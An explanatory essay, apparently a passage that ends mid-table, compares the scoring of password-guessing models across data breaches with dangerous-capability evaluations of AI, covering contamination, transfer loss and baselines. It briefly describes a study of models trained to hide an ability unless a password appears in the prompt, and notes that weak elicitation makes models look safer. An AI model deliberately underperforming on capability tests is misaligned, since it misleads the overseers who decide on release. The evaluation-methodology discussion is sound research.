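# Testing dangerous AI capabilities on unseen real-world targets: what password research across data breaches can teach

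## Capability evaluations, leaked passwords and the question of transfer

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do, or help someone do, something that could cause serious harm, usually breaking into computer networks or developing biological or chemical weapons. AI companies run these evaluations on new models before release, and outside organisations, including government institutes, run others. Each evaluation uses a limited set of tasks, but any real harm would happen elsewhere, such as on a network the evaluators never considered. The value of an evaluation therefore depends on how well its results transfer to targets it didn't include.

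Password researchers face a smaller, simpler version of the same problem. They train a program on passwords leaked from one website, then count how many passwords it can guess from another website's leak. They also run an easier test in which the training and test passwords come from the same leak, and the two scores can differ widely. AI evaluators face a similar choice of test, but they usually know much less about what their models have already seen.

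### What the evaluations are for

*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a framework for comparing language models, defines a dangerous capability as a model's ability to move an adversary along a path of misuse. It distinguishes this potential from realized harm, which also depends on the user's intent, where the model runs and any filter over its output. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, a capability counts as dangerous only once it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". For example, a good explanation of uranium enrichment is of little practical use to most people, who have no centrifuges, but it could matter much more to a state that has them.

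The companies that build the models are the first to use the results. Twelve of them published or updated a safety framework in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts. A key part of these frameworks is the if-then commitment. For example, if a test shows that a model can meaningfully help novices make a biological weapon, the developer tightens security, adds controls on deployment and monitors use. Amazon's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), requires the testing team to report any result over the company's threshold to the senior vice president for model development, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Senior leaders then review the tests of the safeguards "as part of a go/no-go decision".

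In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra, a model the company had not yet released, might meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's own framework. As that framework stood in late 2025, a Critical rating called for a halt to further development until the safeguards reached a matching standard. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from the same month, lists changes to the company's thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons.

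Governments use evaluation results to anticipate risks, and regulators and customers use them to decide how much to trust a company's assurances. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways these results can mislead. A false negative is a dangerous capability that goes undetected, and a false positive is an overestimate of what the model can do. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which should reduce both errors, but in practice evaluators often get little time. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

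Many safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, assume that a model that does not show a capability in evaluations probably cannot cause harm by using it. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) states this assumption explicitly. It holds only if the evaluation resembles the real world in the respects that matter. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evaluation gap" between evaluations and the real world. In one study that it cites, researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as confirming false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still lists among its unsolved questions how far anyone can rely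 on capability assessments for decisions about risk.

### Leaked password lists

A leaked password list is a file of passwords, often with e-mail addresses or user names attached, that was taken from a website and later became public. Careful services store passwords only as hashes, which are scrambled strings that don't directly reveal the original, but some services store plain text. *A Survey on Password Guessing* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) lists recent breaches of both kinds, including 44 million hashed records from the service START and 350,000 plain-text records from BrandNew Tube, both in August 2022. Researchers mostly work with older lists. The RockYou list, for example, came from a gaming company in 2009 and holds 32.6 million passwords, of which only 14.3 million are distinct.

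People choose passwords they can remember, so many choose similar ones, and anyone who knows the common patterns can guess well. The first official report on password guessing, by Morris and Thompson in 1979, used dictionary words and simple alterations of them. Weir and colleagues were later the first to learn the patterns from a database of real passwords, and after their study researchers commonly used leaked lists.

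Research on password guessing is largely defensive. Many websites show a strength meter when a user chooses a new password, and the meter needs to estimate how long the password would survive an attack. *On Deep Learning in Password Guessing, a Survey* (Yu, 2022) explains that researchers now prefer to measure strength by the number of guesses the most efficient attack would need. Administrators can also run a guessing program on existing accounts to find weak passwords. Both uses depend on a good guessing program. Tran and colleagues point out that a meter based on a poor one overestimates strength and lets weak passwords through. AI evaluations carry the same risk, because a half-hearted attempt to elicit a model's dangerous capabilities makes the model look safer than it is.

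Better guessing programs could help criminals crack stolen hashes. *PassGPT+* (2026), a study of password modelling, accepts that any improvement carries some of this risk. It uses only leaks that are already public and widely studied, and it tests on plain text, so it builds no tools for cracking hashes.

A targeted password-guessing attack aims at one person's account and draws on personal details such as a name or birth date. A trawling attack tries to guess as many passwords on a list as possible. *MAYA* (Corrias, De Gaspari and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for password-guessing models, covers only trawling, as the more general case. Only trawling is relevant to the comparison with AI, which concerns what a method can do across a population of targets. The usual score is the match rate, the share of target passwords guessed correctly.

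### Same source, different source

In one experiment from *MAYA*, Corrias and colleagues trained FLA, a 2016 neural network for password guessing, on RockYou passwords. The data a model learns from is its *source set*, in this case the training portion of the RockYou passwords. Researchers then score the model on a *target set*, for instance passwords from the 2012 LinkedIn leak.

A *same-source test* uses items that researchers held out from the collection they trained on. Corrias and colleagues train on 80 percent of a list and test on the other 20 percent. A *cross-distribution test* uses a collection made by other people or under other conditions, as when the RockYou-trained model guesses LinkedIn passwords. *KAPG* (2025), a study of another password-guessing model, calls these tests "intra-site" and "cross-site". Conditions can differ greatly between sites. About 93 percent of 000webhost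 passwords combine letters and digits, which suggests that the site required it, while digit-only passwords are unusually common at the Chinese shop Taobao.

*Overlap* means items that appear in both the source set and the target set. The password "123456", for example, is among the most common on almost every list. Corrias and colleagues delete from the training data any password that also appears in the test data, so the model cannot score by repeating a password it has seen.

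Outsiders can rarely make that deletion for a language model, or even check whether it is necessary. *Contamination* is the exposure of a model to test items or their solutions before the test, for example when the training text includes a web page with a public exam's questions and answers. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) also counts exposure to close variants of the items. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, extend the term further, to answers a model finds during the test.

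The paper opens with two students who both score 92 percent on an exam. One had the answer key beforehand, and that student's result shows *memorization*, which is success that depends on having seen the particular item or its solution. The other reasoned through every question and shows *generalization*, which is success on items not seen before. An examiner who sees only the marks cannot tell which student memorized the answers.

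*Uplift* is the difference between people's performance with AI access and without it. If 30 of 100 novices finish a task with a chatbot and 20 of 100 finish it with a search engine alone, the uplift is 10 percentage points. Organisations use the word differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND uses it for any gain in human performance from AI access, while the UK institute uses it for the help that bad actors might get with harmful tasks. OpenAI seldom uses the word, and when it does, it means the change from one model version to the next.

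### Which test should a decision rest on?

RockYou passwords are easier for FLA to guess than LinkedIn passwords, whichever of the two lists it was trained on. Allowed 500 million guesses, the version that Corrias and colleagues trained on RockYou guessed 60.5 percent of the held-out RockYou passwords and 31.5 percent of the LinkedIn ones. The version they trained on LinkedIn guessed 36.4 percent of the held-out LinkedIn passwords and 45.1 percent of the RockYou ones, so it did better on the unfamiliar list than on its own. The RockYou-trained version's lower score on LinkedIn therefore doesn't show that the model loses half its skill on an unfamiliar list.

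A same-source test can also hide a difference between two models. Yu describes GENPass, which Liu and colleagues designed for attacks across sites. On a single site, it did about as well as an ordinary neural network of the type it contains. Across sites, its match rate was 16 to 30 percent higher than that network's.

An AI system may likewise do well on held-out items from a familiar collection but fail on a distinct real target, or the reverse. This raises the question of which test a safety decision should rest on.

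Testing on a distinct target is more realistic. Attackers commonly hold a leak from a different population from the one they are targeting, as Corrias and colleagues note, and people who misuse an AI system will not be working through benchmark questions. Using a target the model has never seen also removes the part of the score that comes from memorization. Only such a test could support the conclusion in *PassGPT+* that an attacker with a model trained on a single old leak stays reasonably effective against modern passwords, which makes it more urgent to stop relying on passwords alone.

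The same-source test is easier to interpret, however. When a score drops on a new target, the target may be harder, the two collections may differ in kind, or the model may have had too few attempts, and a single score is not enough to tell which. One low score is also weak evidence of safety, since the next target may be easier, as RockYou was for the LinkedIn-trained model. Nor is a distinct target automatically the safer choice. Memorized answers raise a score and tend to cause false alarms in a test for danger, but an unusually hard target lowers the score and can hide a real danger, which is normally the worse mistake for a release decision.

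Either kind of test has six parts, and its result means little until all six are known.

| Part | In the password example | In an AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Source | RockYou passwords used for training | Everything the model learned from, most of it undisclosed |
| Target | LinkedIn passwords | The tasks or software on which evaluators score the model |
| Overlap | Passwords in both lists, deleted before training | Test items or solutions in the training data |
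| Attempts | 500 million guesses | Tries, tokens or hours, and the evaluator's effort to get the model's best performance |
| Baseline | A model trained on LinkedIn itself | Human experts, older models, or people without AI |
| Conclusion | How well such passwords resist an outsider's model | Whether the system has crossed a threshold |

A match rate of 31.5 percent on LinkedIn is quite good for a model that was not trained on LinkedIn, since the model that was trained on it matched only 36.4 percent. The choice of baseline matters here, because the same result looks like a collapse when compared with 60.5 percent.

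The comparison with passwords is an analogy for thinking about AI tests, not an established evaluation standard, and nobody seems to have proposed it in print. The closest idea in AI safety is probably in *Testbed evals*, a post on the forum LessWrong that recommends testing safety methods on varied stand-in problems and measuring how they generalize between domains. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) has little in common with the analogy beyond the word "password". The study trained models to perform well when the prompt contains a password and poorly otherwise, to study how well evaluators can bring out a hidden ability.

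The analogy with password research is weakest for the source set. A password researcher has both the source and target lists and can compare them line by line. AI companies usually disclose little about their training data, so an outside evaluator who calls a target "unseen" is often assuming that the model wasn't trained on it.

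## How a password model is scored on a second breach

PassGAN is a neural network that learns from leaked passwords and produces new strings that resemble them. Hitaj, Gasti and colleagues proposed it in *PassGAN* (2017) as an alternative to the hand-written rules that password-cracking programs relied on, and published an extended version with a stricter evaluation in 2019. PassGAN is no longer a strong model, and it came last on both RockYou and LinkedIn when Corrias and colleagues gave it and five other models the same number of guesses. The evaluation is still useful because it covers two breaches and includes enough counts to work out how much of each score came from passwords already in the training data.

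### One training set, two tests

RockYou had stored its passwords as plain text, so the leaked list includes passwords that are easy to guess and ones that are hard. Hitaj and colleagues kept the 29.6 million passwords of ten characters or fewer and trained PassGAN on 80 percent of them. Many users had chosen the same password, so the training set contained only 9.9 million distinct ones. The other 20 percent, with 3,094,199 distinct passwords, formed the same-source test.

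The cross-distribution test used a list of 43,354,871 distinct LinkedIn passwords of ten characters or fewer. Hackers took the data in 2012, but it did not surface publicly until a seller offered it on a dark-web market in May 2016, according to the *LinkedIn* entry in Have I Been Pwned's public register of breaches. Thorsheim (2016) noted in *Complete Linkedin breach from 2012 up for sale* that LinkedIn had a stricter password policy than RockYou.

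PassGAN made about 7 billion distinct guesses, and Hitaj and colleagues counted how many passwords on each test list those guesses matched. They then deleted every test password that also appeared in the training data and counted again. The last two rows below are calculated by subtraction.

| | RockYou test | LinkedIn test |
|---|---|---|
| All distinct passwords | 3,094,199 | 43,354,871 |
| Matched | 1,350,178 (43.6%) | 10,478,322 (24.2%) |
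| Passwords not in the training data | 1,978,367 | 40,593,536 |
| Matched | 676,439 (34.2%) | 8,878,284 (21.9%) |
| Passwords in the training data | 1,115,832 | 2,761,335 |
| Matched | 673,739 (60.4%) | 1,600,038 (57.9%) |

The paper's introduction misprints the two rates for passwords outside the training data as 34.6 and 34.2 percent, which makes it look as if PassGAN's rate barely fell on LinkedIn. The correct rates are 34.2 and 21.9 percent, based on the paper's tables and the counts printed beside the wrong percentages.

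These counts treat a password as one item, however many people used it. *LinkedIn Revisited* (Redman, 2016) counted 1,135,936 LinkedIn accounts with the password "123456", yet a model that guesses it gets a single match. The match rate can therefore understate the share of accounts at risk. At one point in May 2016, Redman's team had recovered 69 percent of the distinct LinkedIn passwords, which covered 81 percent of the accounts. The 2017 version of *PassGAN* reported a match rate of 46.9 percent for RockYou, counting repeats, and 11.5 percent for LinkedIn, where only distinct passwords were available. The two rates are hard to compare because they count passwords differently.

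The ten-character limit also makes the LinkedIn passwords look easier to guess than they were. It excluded about 9 percent of the RockYou passwords (counting repeats) but 28 percent of the distinct LinkedIn ones. PassGAN produced nothing longer than ten characters, so it could not have matched any password the limit excluded. Its 10,478,322 matches are 17.4 percent of all 60,065,486 distinct passwords on the LinkedIn list.

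### How overlap changes the score

Any match rate on a mixed list is a weighted average of two rates, one for the items in the training data ("seen") and one for the rest ("unseen"):

match rate = (overlap share × match rate on seen items) + (unseen share × match rate on unseen items)

With PassGAN's figures, this gives:

- RockYou: (0.3606 × 0.6038) + (0.6394 × 0.3419) = 0.436
- LinkedIn: (0.0637 × 0.5794) + (0.9363 × 0.2187) = 0.242

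PassGAN matched passwords that were in its training data at nearly the same rate on both test lists, about 60 percent on RockYou and 58 percent on LinkedIn. But more than a third of the RockYou test list was in the training data, compared with about 6 percent of the LinkedIn list. Passwords from the training data therefore made up half of the RockYou matches but only 15 percent of the LinkedIn matches.

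Much of the apparent drop between the two sites comes from this difference in overlap. PassGAN scored 19.5 points lower on LinkedIn than on RockYou before the deletion, and 12.3 points lower after it. If the LinkedIn test had overlapped with the training data as much as the RockYou test did, and PassGAN had guessed seen and unseen passwords at the same rates as before, it would have scored 34.9 percent on LinkedIn instead of 24.2.

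A score like this can be compared with what a program would achieve by repeating its training data. Parish, Cushing and colleagues (2020) built such a program, the Identity guesser, in *Password Guessers Under a Microscope*. It outputs the training passwords in order of popularity and then stops. It matches every seen item and no unseen ones, so its score equals the overlap share. On PassGAN's RockYou test it would have scored 36.1 percent with fewer than 10 million guesses, not far below the 43.6 percent that PassGAN reached with 7 billion. On LinkedIn it would have scored 6.4 percent, against PassGAN's 24.2. PassGAN's RockYou score before the deletion is therefore weak evidence that it had learned anything general about passwords, and its LinkedIn score is much better evidence.

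Parish and colleagues found that repeating passwords from the training list also works well between real sites. They trained five guessing programs and the Identity guesser on each of six leaks and tested them on the other five. With a limit of one million guesses, only one of the five programs beat the Identity guesser on average, by about a third of a percentage point. Repetition worked much less well when the training list differed greatly from the targets. After training on the 000webhost leak, the least similar of the six, the Identity guesser guessed an average of 15.4 percent of passwords with a limit of 300 million guesses, while the best program averaged 43.6 percent.

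Someone testing a language model usually knows only the total on the left of the equation and cannot split it into seen and unseen parts.

### Shared passwords are also the easiest

The seen rate can overstate memorization. PassGAN matched 60 percent of the RockYou passwords it had trained on and only 34 percent of the others, but the first group is mostly popular passwords, which tend to be short and simple. A good model would guess many of them without having seen them.

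The password "123456", for example, made up 0.98 percent of the RockYou training passwords and 1.01 percent of PassGAN's output. PassGAN may have memorized that string, or it may have learned to count upward from training on "12345" and "1234567", which are also common, and the match would look the same either way. PassGAN also failed to produce about 40 percent of the seen passwords on each list, so it was not simply reproducing its training data.

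If the 80/20 split was random, nearly every password left in the RockYou test after the shared ones were deleted must have belonged to a single account. A password that two RockYou accounts used had only a 4 percent chance of landing in the test portion both times, and one that three accounts used had a 0.8 percent chance of landing there all three times. The LinkedIn test lost only the passwords that were also in the RockYou training data, so it could still contain some that were popular on LinkedIn alone, such as passwords based on the company's name. The 12.3-point gap is therefore between a list of mostly one-off passwords and a more varied list from a site with stricter rules.

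Corrias and colleagues delete passwords from the training data rather than the test data mainly to keep scores from different experiments comparable. If they deleted from the test data, every change to the training set would also change the test. Their method also keeps common passwords in the test, but it makes the training data less realistic, since a real attacker would have no reason to discard the most popular passwords. To isolate memorization, researchers would need to train the same model with and without a given password and compare how readily each version produces it.

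### The ranking of rival tools changed

Hitaj and colleagues compared PassGAN with six other guessing methods, all starting from the same RockYou training passwords. Three of the six are sets of rules, Best64, gen2 and SpiderLabs, which the password-cracking programs HashCat and John the Ripper apply to a list of words. A Markov model predicts each character from the few before it. PCFG, which grew out of the work of Weir and colleagues, learns common structures, such as a word followed by two digits. FLA is the neural network that Corrias and colleagues later tested. The match rates below exclude passwords that appeared in the training data.

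| Method | Distinct guesses | RockYou (rank among the six) | LinkedIn (rank among the six) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLA | 747 million | 33.0% (1) | 20.4% (1) |
| HashCat, Best64 | 362 million | 31.8% (2) | 17.7% (3) |
| HashCat, gen2 | 1 billion | 30.2% (3) | 15.5% (5) |
| Markov model | 494 million | 26.9% (4) | 14.4% (6) |
| PCFG | 1 billion | 24.6% (5) | 18.0% (2) |
| John the Ripper, SpiderLabs | 1 billion | 23.3% (6) | 16.9% (4) |
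| PassGAN | 7.1 billion | 34.2% | 21.9% |

PCFG was second to last on RockYou but second on LinkedIn, ahead of both HashCat rule sets. Someone choosing a tool for LinkedIn from the RockYou results alone would have ranked PCFG below the Markov model, which did worst on LinkedIn. Each method made the same guesses against both lists, so the reversal must come from the targets. Corrias and colleagues later saw something similar when they trained and tested on the same site. PCFG came within a few points of FLA on LinkedIn and 000webhost, the two hardest of their eight lists.

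The unequal numbers of guesses make it much harder to say which method is best. PassGAN had between 7 and 20 times as many guesses as its rivals. When it had about as many as Best64, it matched only 15.1 percent of the RockYou list. Hitaj and colleagues also treated the rivals differently from each other. They used everything that Best64 produced, but for gen2 and SpiderLabs they drew a random billion guesses from a larger output. A random sample can leave out many of a rule set's best guesses, so those two methods may be stronger than they look here.

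PassGAN's LinkedIn rate was 64 percent of its RockYou rate. Four of its six rivals kept a smaller share of their rates, but PCFG kept 73 percent and John the Ripper 72 percent, so Hitaj and colleagues are only partly right to call PassGAN's drop "modest, especially compared to other tools". They also state that PassGAN needed no more guesses on LinkedIn than on RockYou to catch up with the other tools, but in their tables it needed 3.6 billion instead of 2.1 billion to overtake PCFG, and 2.7 billion instead of 1.4 billion to overtake John the Ripper.

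In September 2017, soon after the paper appeared, a contributor to a mailing list run by Openwall (2017), the project behind John the Ripper, called its comparisons "a bit of a mess". He objected that the paper tested John the Ripper with the SpiderLabs rules instead of the default ones, and that it claimed PassGAN and Best64 together cracked more passwords than Best64 alone without trying Best64 with anything else. The 2019 version makes the same claim with larger numbers. Adding PassGAN's guesses raised Best64's matches by 51 percent on RockYou and 73 percent on LinkedIn, but it also added 7 billion guesses to Best64's 362 million. Another method might have added as many matches with as many extra guesses, and the paper does not make that comparison.

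### Missing passwords on the LinkedIn list

Researchers can read a leaked password only if the site stored it as plain text or somebody has since cracked the hash. *Generative Deep Learning Techniques for Password Generation* (2020) points out that this biases all the available password data. The LinkedIn passwords leaked as hashes, so the list that Hitaj and colleagues used contains only those that earlier tools had recovered. Leaving out the uncracked passwords raises the match rate of any method tested on the list. The list may also favour methods that resemble the tools used to recover it, and Hitaj and colleagues suggest that this gave the rule-based programs an advantage.

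In this case the bias was probably small. Redman counted 61,829,207 distinct hashes in the full LinkedIn leak, and the list of recovered passwords held 60,065,486, or about 97 percent. Even if all of the roughly 1.8 million missing passwords had been short enough for the test and PassGAN had failed on every one, its score on unseen LinkedIn passwords would have fallen only from 21.9 to 21.0 percent.

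An earlier copy of the list would have inflated scores more. When Redman's team had recovered 69 percent of the distinct passwords, about 19 million were still missing, presumably the harder ones. PassGAN's matches are 17 percent of the full leak, counting passwords of every length. If all of those matches had been among the passwords already recovered, the same guesses would have scored 24.5 percent on the shorter list. Any test built from problems that somebody has already solved risks inflating scores in this way, and the size of the risk depends on how many problems remain unsolved.

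Parish and colleagues avoided the bias by testing against the complete set of LinkedIn hashes. Researchers can hash a guess and compare it with the leaked hashes without knowing the passwords, so a password that nobody has cracked still counts as a miss if no guess matches it. They trained on six leaks combined and allowed each method up to 2 billion guesses. The best method, a neural network, matched 63.1 percent of the LinkedIn passwords. The Identity guesser, which only guesses passwords from the training data, matched 47.6 percent before it ran out at 67 million guesses. These rates are not comparable with PassGAN's, because the training data was far larger and the LinkedIn list included repeated passwords. But they show how much of a high score on a second site can come solely from overlap between the training and test passwords.

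### Baselines tuned on the target

The rule-based programs had a further advantage on LinkedIn. People improve cracking rules by checking which ones work on real leaks, and according to Hitaj and colleagues, the rule sets in their comparison had been tuned for several years on leaks that included RockYou and LinkedIn. LinkedIn was therefore an unseen target for PassGAN but not for the people who wrote the rules. Deleting shared passwords from the test does not remove this advantage, because the rules reflect the general habits of LinkedIn users as well as particular passwords.

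The tuning probably raised the rule-based programs' scores on LinkedIn above what they would get on a new breach. This biases the comparison against PassGAN, but PassGAN's extra guesses bias it in the other direction, and the published results do not show which effect is larger. The tuning also makes the rule-based scores a poor guide to how well an outsider would do against LinkedIn passwords. Best64 and gen2 still lost a larger share of their match rate than PassGAN did between RockYou and LinkedIn, but they had been tuned on both leaks, so the drop is not a reliable measure of how well they transfer to a new breach.

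PassGAN's RockYou score has a milder version of this flaw. During training, Hitaj and colleagues repeatedly checked PassGAN's guesses against the RockYou test passwords and stopped when the number of matches levelled off. They therefore used the same passwords to choose the final model and to score it. They could have avoided this by setting aside a third portion of RockYou for deciding when to stop. They did not use the LinkedIn passwords to make that decision, so the RockYou score may be slightly too high by comparison, and the 12.3-point gap slightly too wide.

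## How much performance is lost between one breach and another

In the 2019 evaluation, PassGAN matched 34 percent of the unseen RockYou passwords but only 22 percent of the unseen LinkedIn ones. Hitaj and colleagues did not train a version on LinkedIn, so their results can't show whether PassGAN transferred badly or LinkedIn passwords were harder to guess. Corrias and colleagues later rebuilt PassGAN for their benchmark and trained it on each site separately. With 500 million guesses, the RockYou-trained version matched 12.4 percent of held-out RockYou passwords and 4.7 percent of LinkedIn ones. The LinkedIn-trained version matched only 4.0 percent of the LinkedIn passwords. In this test, then, the RockYou-trained version scored lower on LinkedIn because LinkedIn passwords were harder to guess, rather than because it had trained on a different site.

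That 4.0 percent is a *target-trained reference*, the score a model gets on a target after training on other data from that target. *Transfer loss* is this reference minus the score the same kind of model gets on the same target after training on data from elsewhere. Corrias and colleagues use neither term, but their tables contain the numbers for both.

### Six models and eight leaks

The benchmark's eight leaks range from 376,000 passwords (the dating site Ashley Madison) to 61 million (LinkedIn). The models FLA and PassGPT build a password one character at a time, FLA with an older type of neural network and PassGPT with the architecture of the language model GPT-2. PassGAN and its successor PLR-GAN are trained against a second network that separates real passwords from generated ones. PassFlow converts passwords into points in a continuous space and back again, and VGPT2 combines a similar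 space with parts of GPT-2. In the version published at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2026, Corrias and colleagues add two traditional machine-learning methods, which they describe as still highly competitive in many scenarios.

For the tests discussed here, Corrias and colleagues dropped every password longer than 12 characters and removed repeats from the test portion of each leak. Each test portion stays the same whichever leak a model was trained on, so one model's score on it can be subtracted from another's.

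They ran two sets of cross-distribution tests. The cross-community tests use RockYou, LinkedIn and the web host 000webhost, which they class as English-language sites with different users. The cross-culture tests use RockYou, the Russian e-mail service Mail.ru and the Chinese shop Taobao. The distinction is only approximate, because LinkedIn's ten most common passwords include "jaimatadi" and "iloveindia", and one of 000webhost's top ten contains a Russian word typed on a Latin keyboard.

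### A harder target or poor transfer

FLA was the strongest of the six models. The table shows its percentage match rates in the cross-community tests and the transfer loss, calculated by subtraction.

| Target | Trained on the target | Trained elsewhere | Transfer loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 36.37 | 31.53 (RockYou) | 4.84 |
| LinkedIn | 36.37 | 22.81 (000webhost) | 13.56 |
| 000webhost | 32.28 | 19.01 (LinkedIn) | 13.27 |
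| 000webhost | 32.28 | 17.31 (RockYou) | 14.97 |
| RockYou | 60.47 | 45.09 (LinkedIn) | 15.38 |
| RockYou | 60.47 | 26.72 (000webhost) | 33.75 |

The RockYou-trained model scored 60.47 percent on held-out RockYou passwords, so it appears to fall by 29 points on LinkedIn and 43 points on 000webhost. Either fall is the sum of two parts:

fall in score = (reference on the source − reference on the target) + transfer loss

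- RockYou to LinkedIn: 28.94 = 24.10 + 4.84
- RockYou to 000webhost: 43.16 = 28.19 + 14.97

Five-sixths of the drop in performance on LinkedIn is due to its passwords being harder to guess. The 000webhost passwords are harder still, but FLA also transferred badly to them. It guessed little more than half as many as a model trained on that site's passwords.

Differences between the password lists explain much of both results. About half of all RockYou passwords have seven characters or fewer, compared with 20 percent on LinkedIn and 14 percent on 000webhost, and every model in the benchmark guesses short passwords more easily. Longer passwords make a target harder for every model, including one trained on that target. The transfer loss on 000webhost probably comes from the site's apparent rule that a password must mix letters and digits. About 60 percent of RockYou passwords contain only letters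 or only digits, compared with under half a percent on 000webhost. Many guesses from a model trained on RockYou will therefore be strings that 000webhost seems to have refused.

A rise in score can also hide a transfer loss. The LinkedIn-trained FLA scored higher on RockYou than on LinkedIn, but 15 points below the 60 percent that a model trained on RockYou would have scored there. That loss was about three times as large as the RockYou-trained model's loss on LinkedIn. Comparing only how far each model's score fell from one breach to the other would have ranked the two models in the wrong order.

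FLA lost 25 to 37 points when transferred across cultures. A change of language did not always reduce performance more than a change of password rules. The RockYou-trained model lost 45 percent of the reference score on Russian Mail.ru and 46 percent on English-language 000webhost. Models trained on Mail.ru and 000webhost lost 55 and 56 percent, respectively, when tested on RockYou. How similar two sites seem to a person is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will transfer between them.

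An AI evaluator who sees a model score 60 percent on a benchmark and 17 percent on unfamiliar tasks faces the same puzzle, usually without a reference model trained on the target to solve it. Training a second copy of a large model on the target would be expensive, and unwise if the target is a dangerous task. Scores from human experts or other models on the unfamiliar tasks can show that the tasks are hard, but they don't measure how much better this model would have done with practice on them, as a target-trained reference does.

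### The reference can move

The reference score of a model trained on the target depends on how much of the target's data it learned from. Corrias and colleagues trained each model on LinkedIn samples of different sizes. FLA guessed 18.5 percent of the test passwords after training on one million LinkedIn passwords, 37.9 percent after five million and 41.1 percent after ten million. With the full set of about 40 million, its score fell to 36.4 percent. They call this drop anomalous and do not explain it.

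RockYou supplied only about ten million training passwords, so the fairest reference for the RockYou-trained model is probably the score of a model trained on the same number of LinkedIn passwords. With that reference, FLA's transfer loss on LinkedIn rises from 4.8 points to 9.5, and the harder target accounts for two-thirds of the fall instead of five-sixths. PassGPT's transfer loss drops from 6.5 points to 3.2, because PassGPT kept improving as its training set grew. Difficulty is still the larger part of the fall for both models, but the transfer loss could easily be half or twice the figure in the table. The loss on 000webhost is less uncertain, because 000webhost is a somewhat smaller list than RockYou and its reference model did not have the advantage of more training data.

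The same samples can be used to estimate how many LinkedIn passwords a model needs to match its LinkedIn score after training on ten million RockYou passwords. PassGPT needed about five million, which gave it a score of 22.0 percent, compared with 22.1 percent after training on RockYou. FLA needed between three and five million.

Overlap between leaks is harder to correct for. Corrias and colleagues delete the test passwords from the training data when they split a single leak, but they don't say how they handled passwords that appear in two leaks. They describe training each model once for each combination of leak and maximum password length, which suggests that they did not filter the training set for every pair of sites. If so, the RockYou model's training data included some of the LinkedIn test passwords, while the LinkedIn-trained reference model's data included none.

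Passwords that appear in both the RockYou training data and LinkedIn would make the transfer loss look too small. In the PassGAN evaluation, about 6 percent of the distinct LinkedIn passwords were also in the RockYou training data. The share is probably lower in the benchmark, because deleting RockYou's test passwords from its training data removes most of the popular ones. FLA would also have guessed many of the shared passwords without having seen them. The overlap may therefore hide only a point or two of loss, but that would be large relative to FLA's measured loss of 5 points on LinkedIn.

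The bias could be larger with RockYou as the target. Almost every password appears only once on the LinkedIn list, so a popular one such as "123456" had an 80 percent chance of being in the training portion. The LinkedIn model may therefore have been trained on many of the popular passwords in the RockYou test, while the RockYou reference model was trained on none of them.

### A small loss can mean a weak model

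Besides the individual scores, Corrias and colleagues publish an average percentage loss for each model. They give no formula and describe it only as the "weighted average loss relative to the in-distribution setting". That could mean relative to the model's score on its own source, or to the score of a model trained on the target. The published figures fit a comparison with the target-trained score, weighted roughly by test set size. A comparison with the source score would make PassFlow's average loss across communities negative, because its 000webhost-trained version scored 2.7 percent on 000webhost and 11.4 percent on RockYou, but the published figure is a loss of 6.84 percent. Their loss is therefore a relative form of transfer loss, and LinkedIn, with by far the most test passwords, dominates the cross-community average.

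| Average, in percent | FLA | PassGPT | PassFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match rate, same source (eight leaks) | 49.21 | 37.21 | 12.76 |
| Match rate, across communities | 27.72 | 17.72 | 7.13 |
| Match rate, across cultures | 23.27 | 14.24 | 16.17 |
| Loss, across communities | 30.13 | 42.15 | 6.84 |
| Loss, across cultures | 58.53 | 66.15 | 14.58 |

PassFlow has the smallest loss in both settings, and the paper calls it the most robust model. But FLA guessed almost four times as many passwords across communities and nearly 50 percent more across cultures. Trained on RockYou and tested on 000webhost, PassFlow matched 3.6 percent of passwords, while the version trained on 000webhost matched 2.7 percent, so its loss was negative. FLA lost almost half of its reference score on the same pair but still matched 17.3 percent, which made it a much greater threat to 000webhost.

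A percentage loss doesn't reflect how high the reference was. A program that printed the same guesses whatever it was trained on would have a loss of zero. PassFlow somewhat resembles such a program. It matched 28 percent of passwords with four to seven characters but only 1.3 percent of those with eight to ten, and its guesses were on average the least like human passwords of any model in the benchmark. Short passwords are the easiest to guess without knowing much about the people who chose them. PassFlow learned relatively little from its source, so training it on the wrong source reduced its performance only a little. Corrias and colleagues similarly suggest that the weaker models in general lack the capacity to capture the fine detail of their training data, and so generalize more broadly but less accurately.

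The score on the target matters more for judging danger than the loss in performance does. The loss helps explain the score and can indicate how much an attacker would gain by obtaining data from the target.

### The ranking reversed across cultures

PassGPT guessed nearly three times as many passwords as PassFlow in the same-source tests, 37.21 percent against 12.76 percent. In the cross-cultural tests, PassFlow guessed more, 16.17 percent against 14.24 percent. Anyone who had chosen between them on same-source results would have picked the weaker model for a target from another culture.

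Those averages exaggerate the change because the same-source figures cover all eight leaks and the cross-culture figures cover only three. PassFlow's average even rises between the two, another effect of easier targets. On the same three leaks, weighted equally, PassGPT led PassFlow 40.0 to 20.1 percent in the same-source tests and trailed it 14.9 to 15.7 percent across cultures. The order still reverses, but PassFlow leads by less than one percentage point.

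It also depends on which leak the models learned from, as the individual match rates show.

| Training leak and target | PassGPT | PassFlow |
|---|---|---|
| RockYou to Mail.ru | 22.30 | 14.86 |
| RockYou to Taobao | 13.65 | 9.83 |
| Mail.ru to RockYou | 15.82 | 16.35 |
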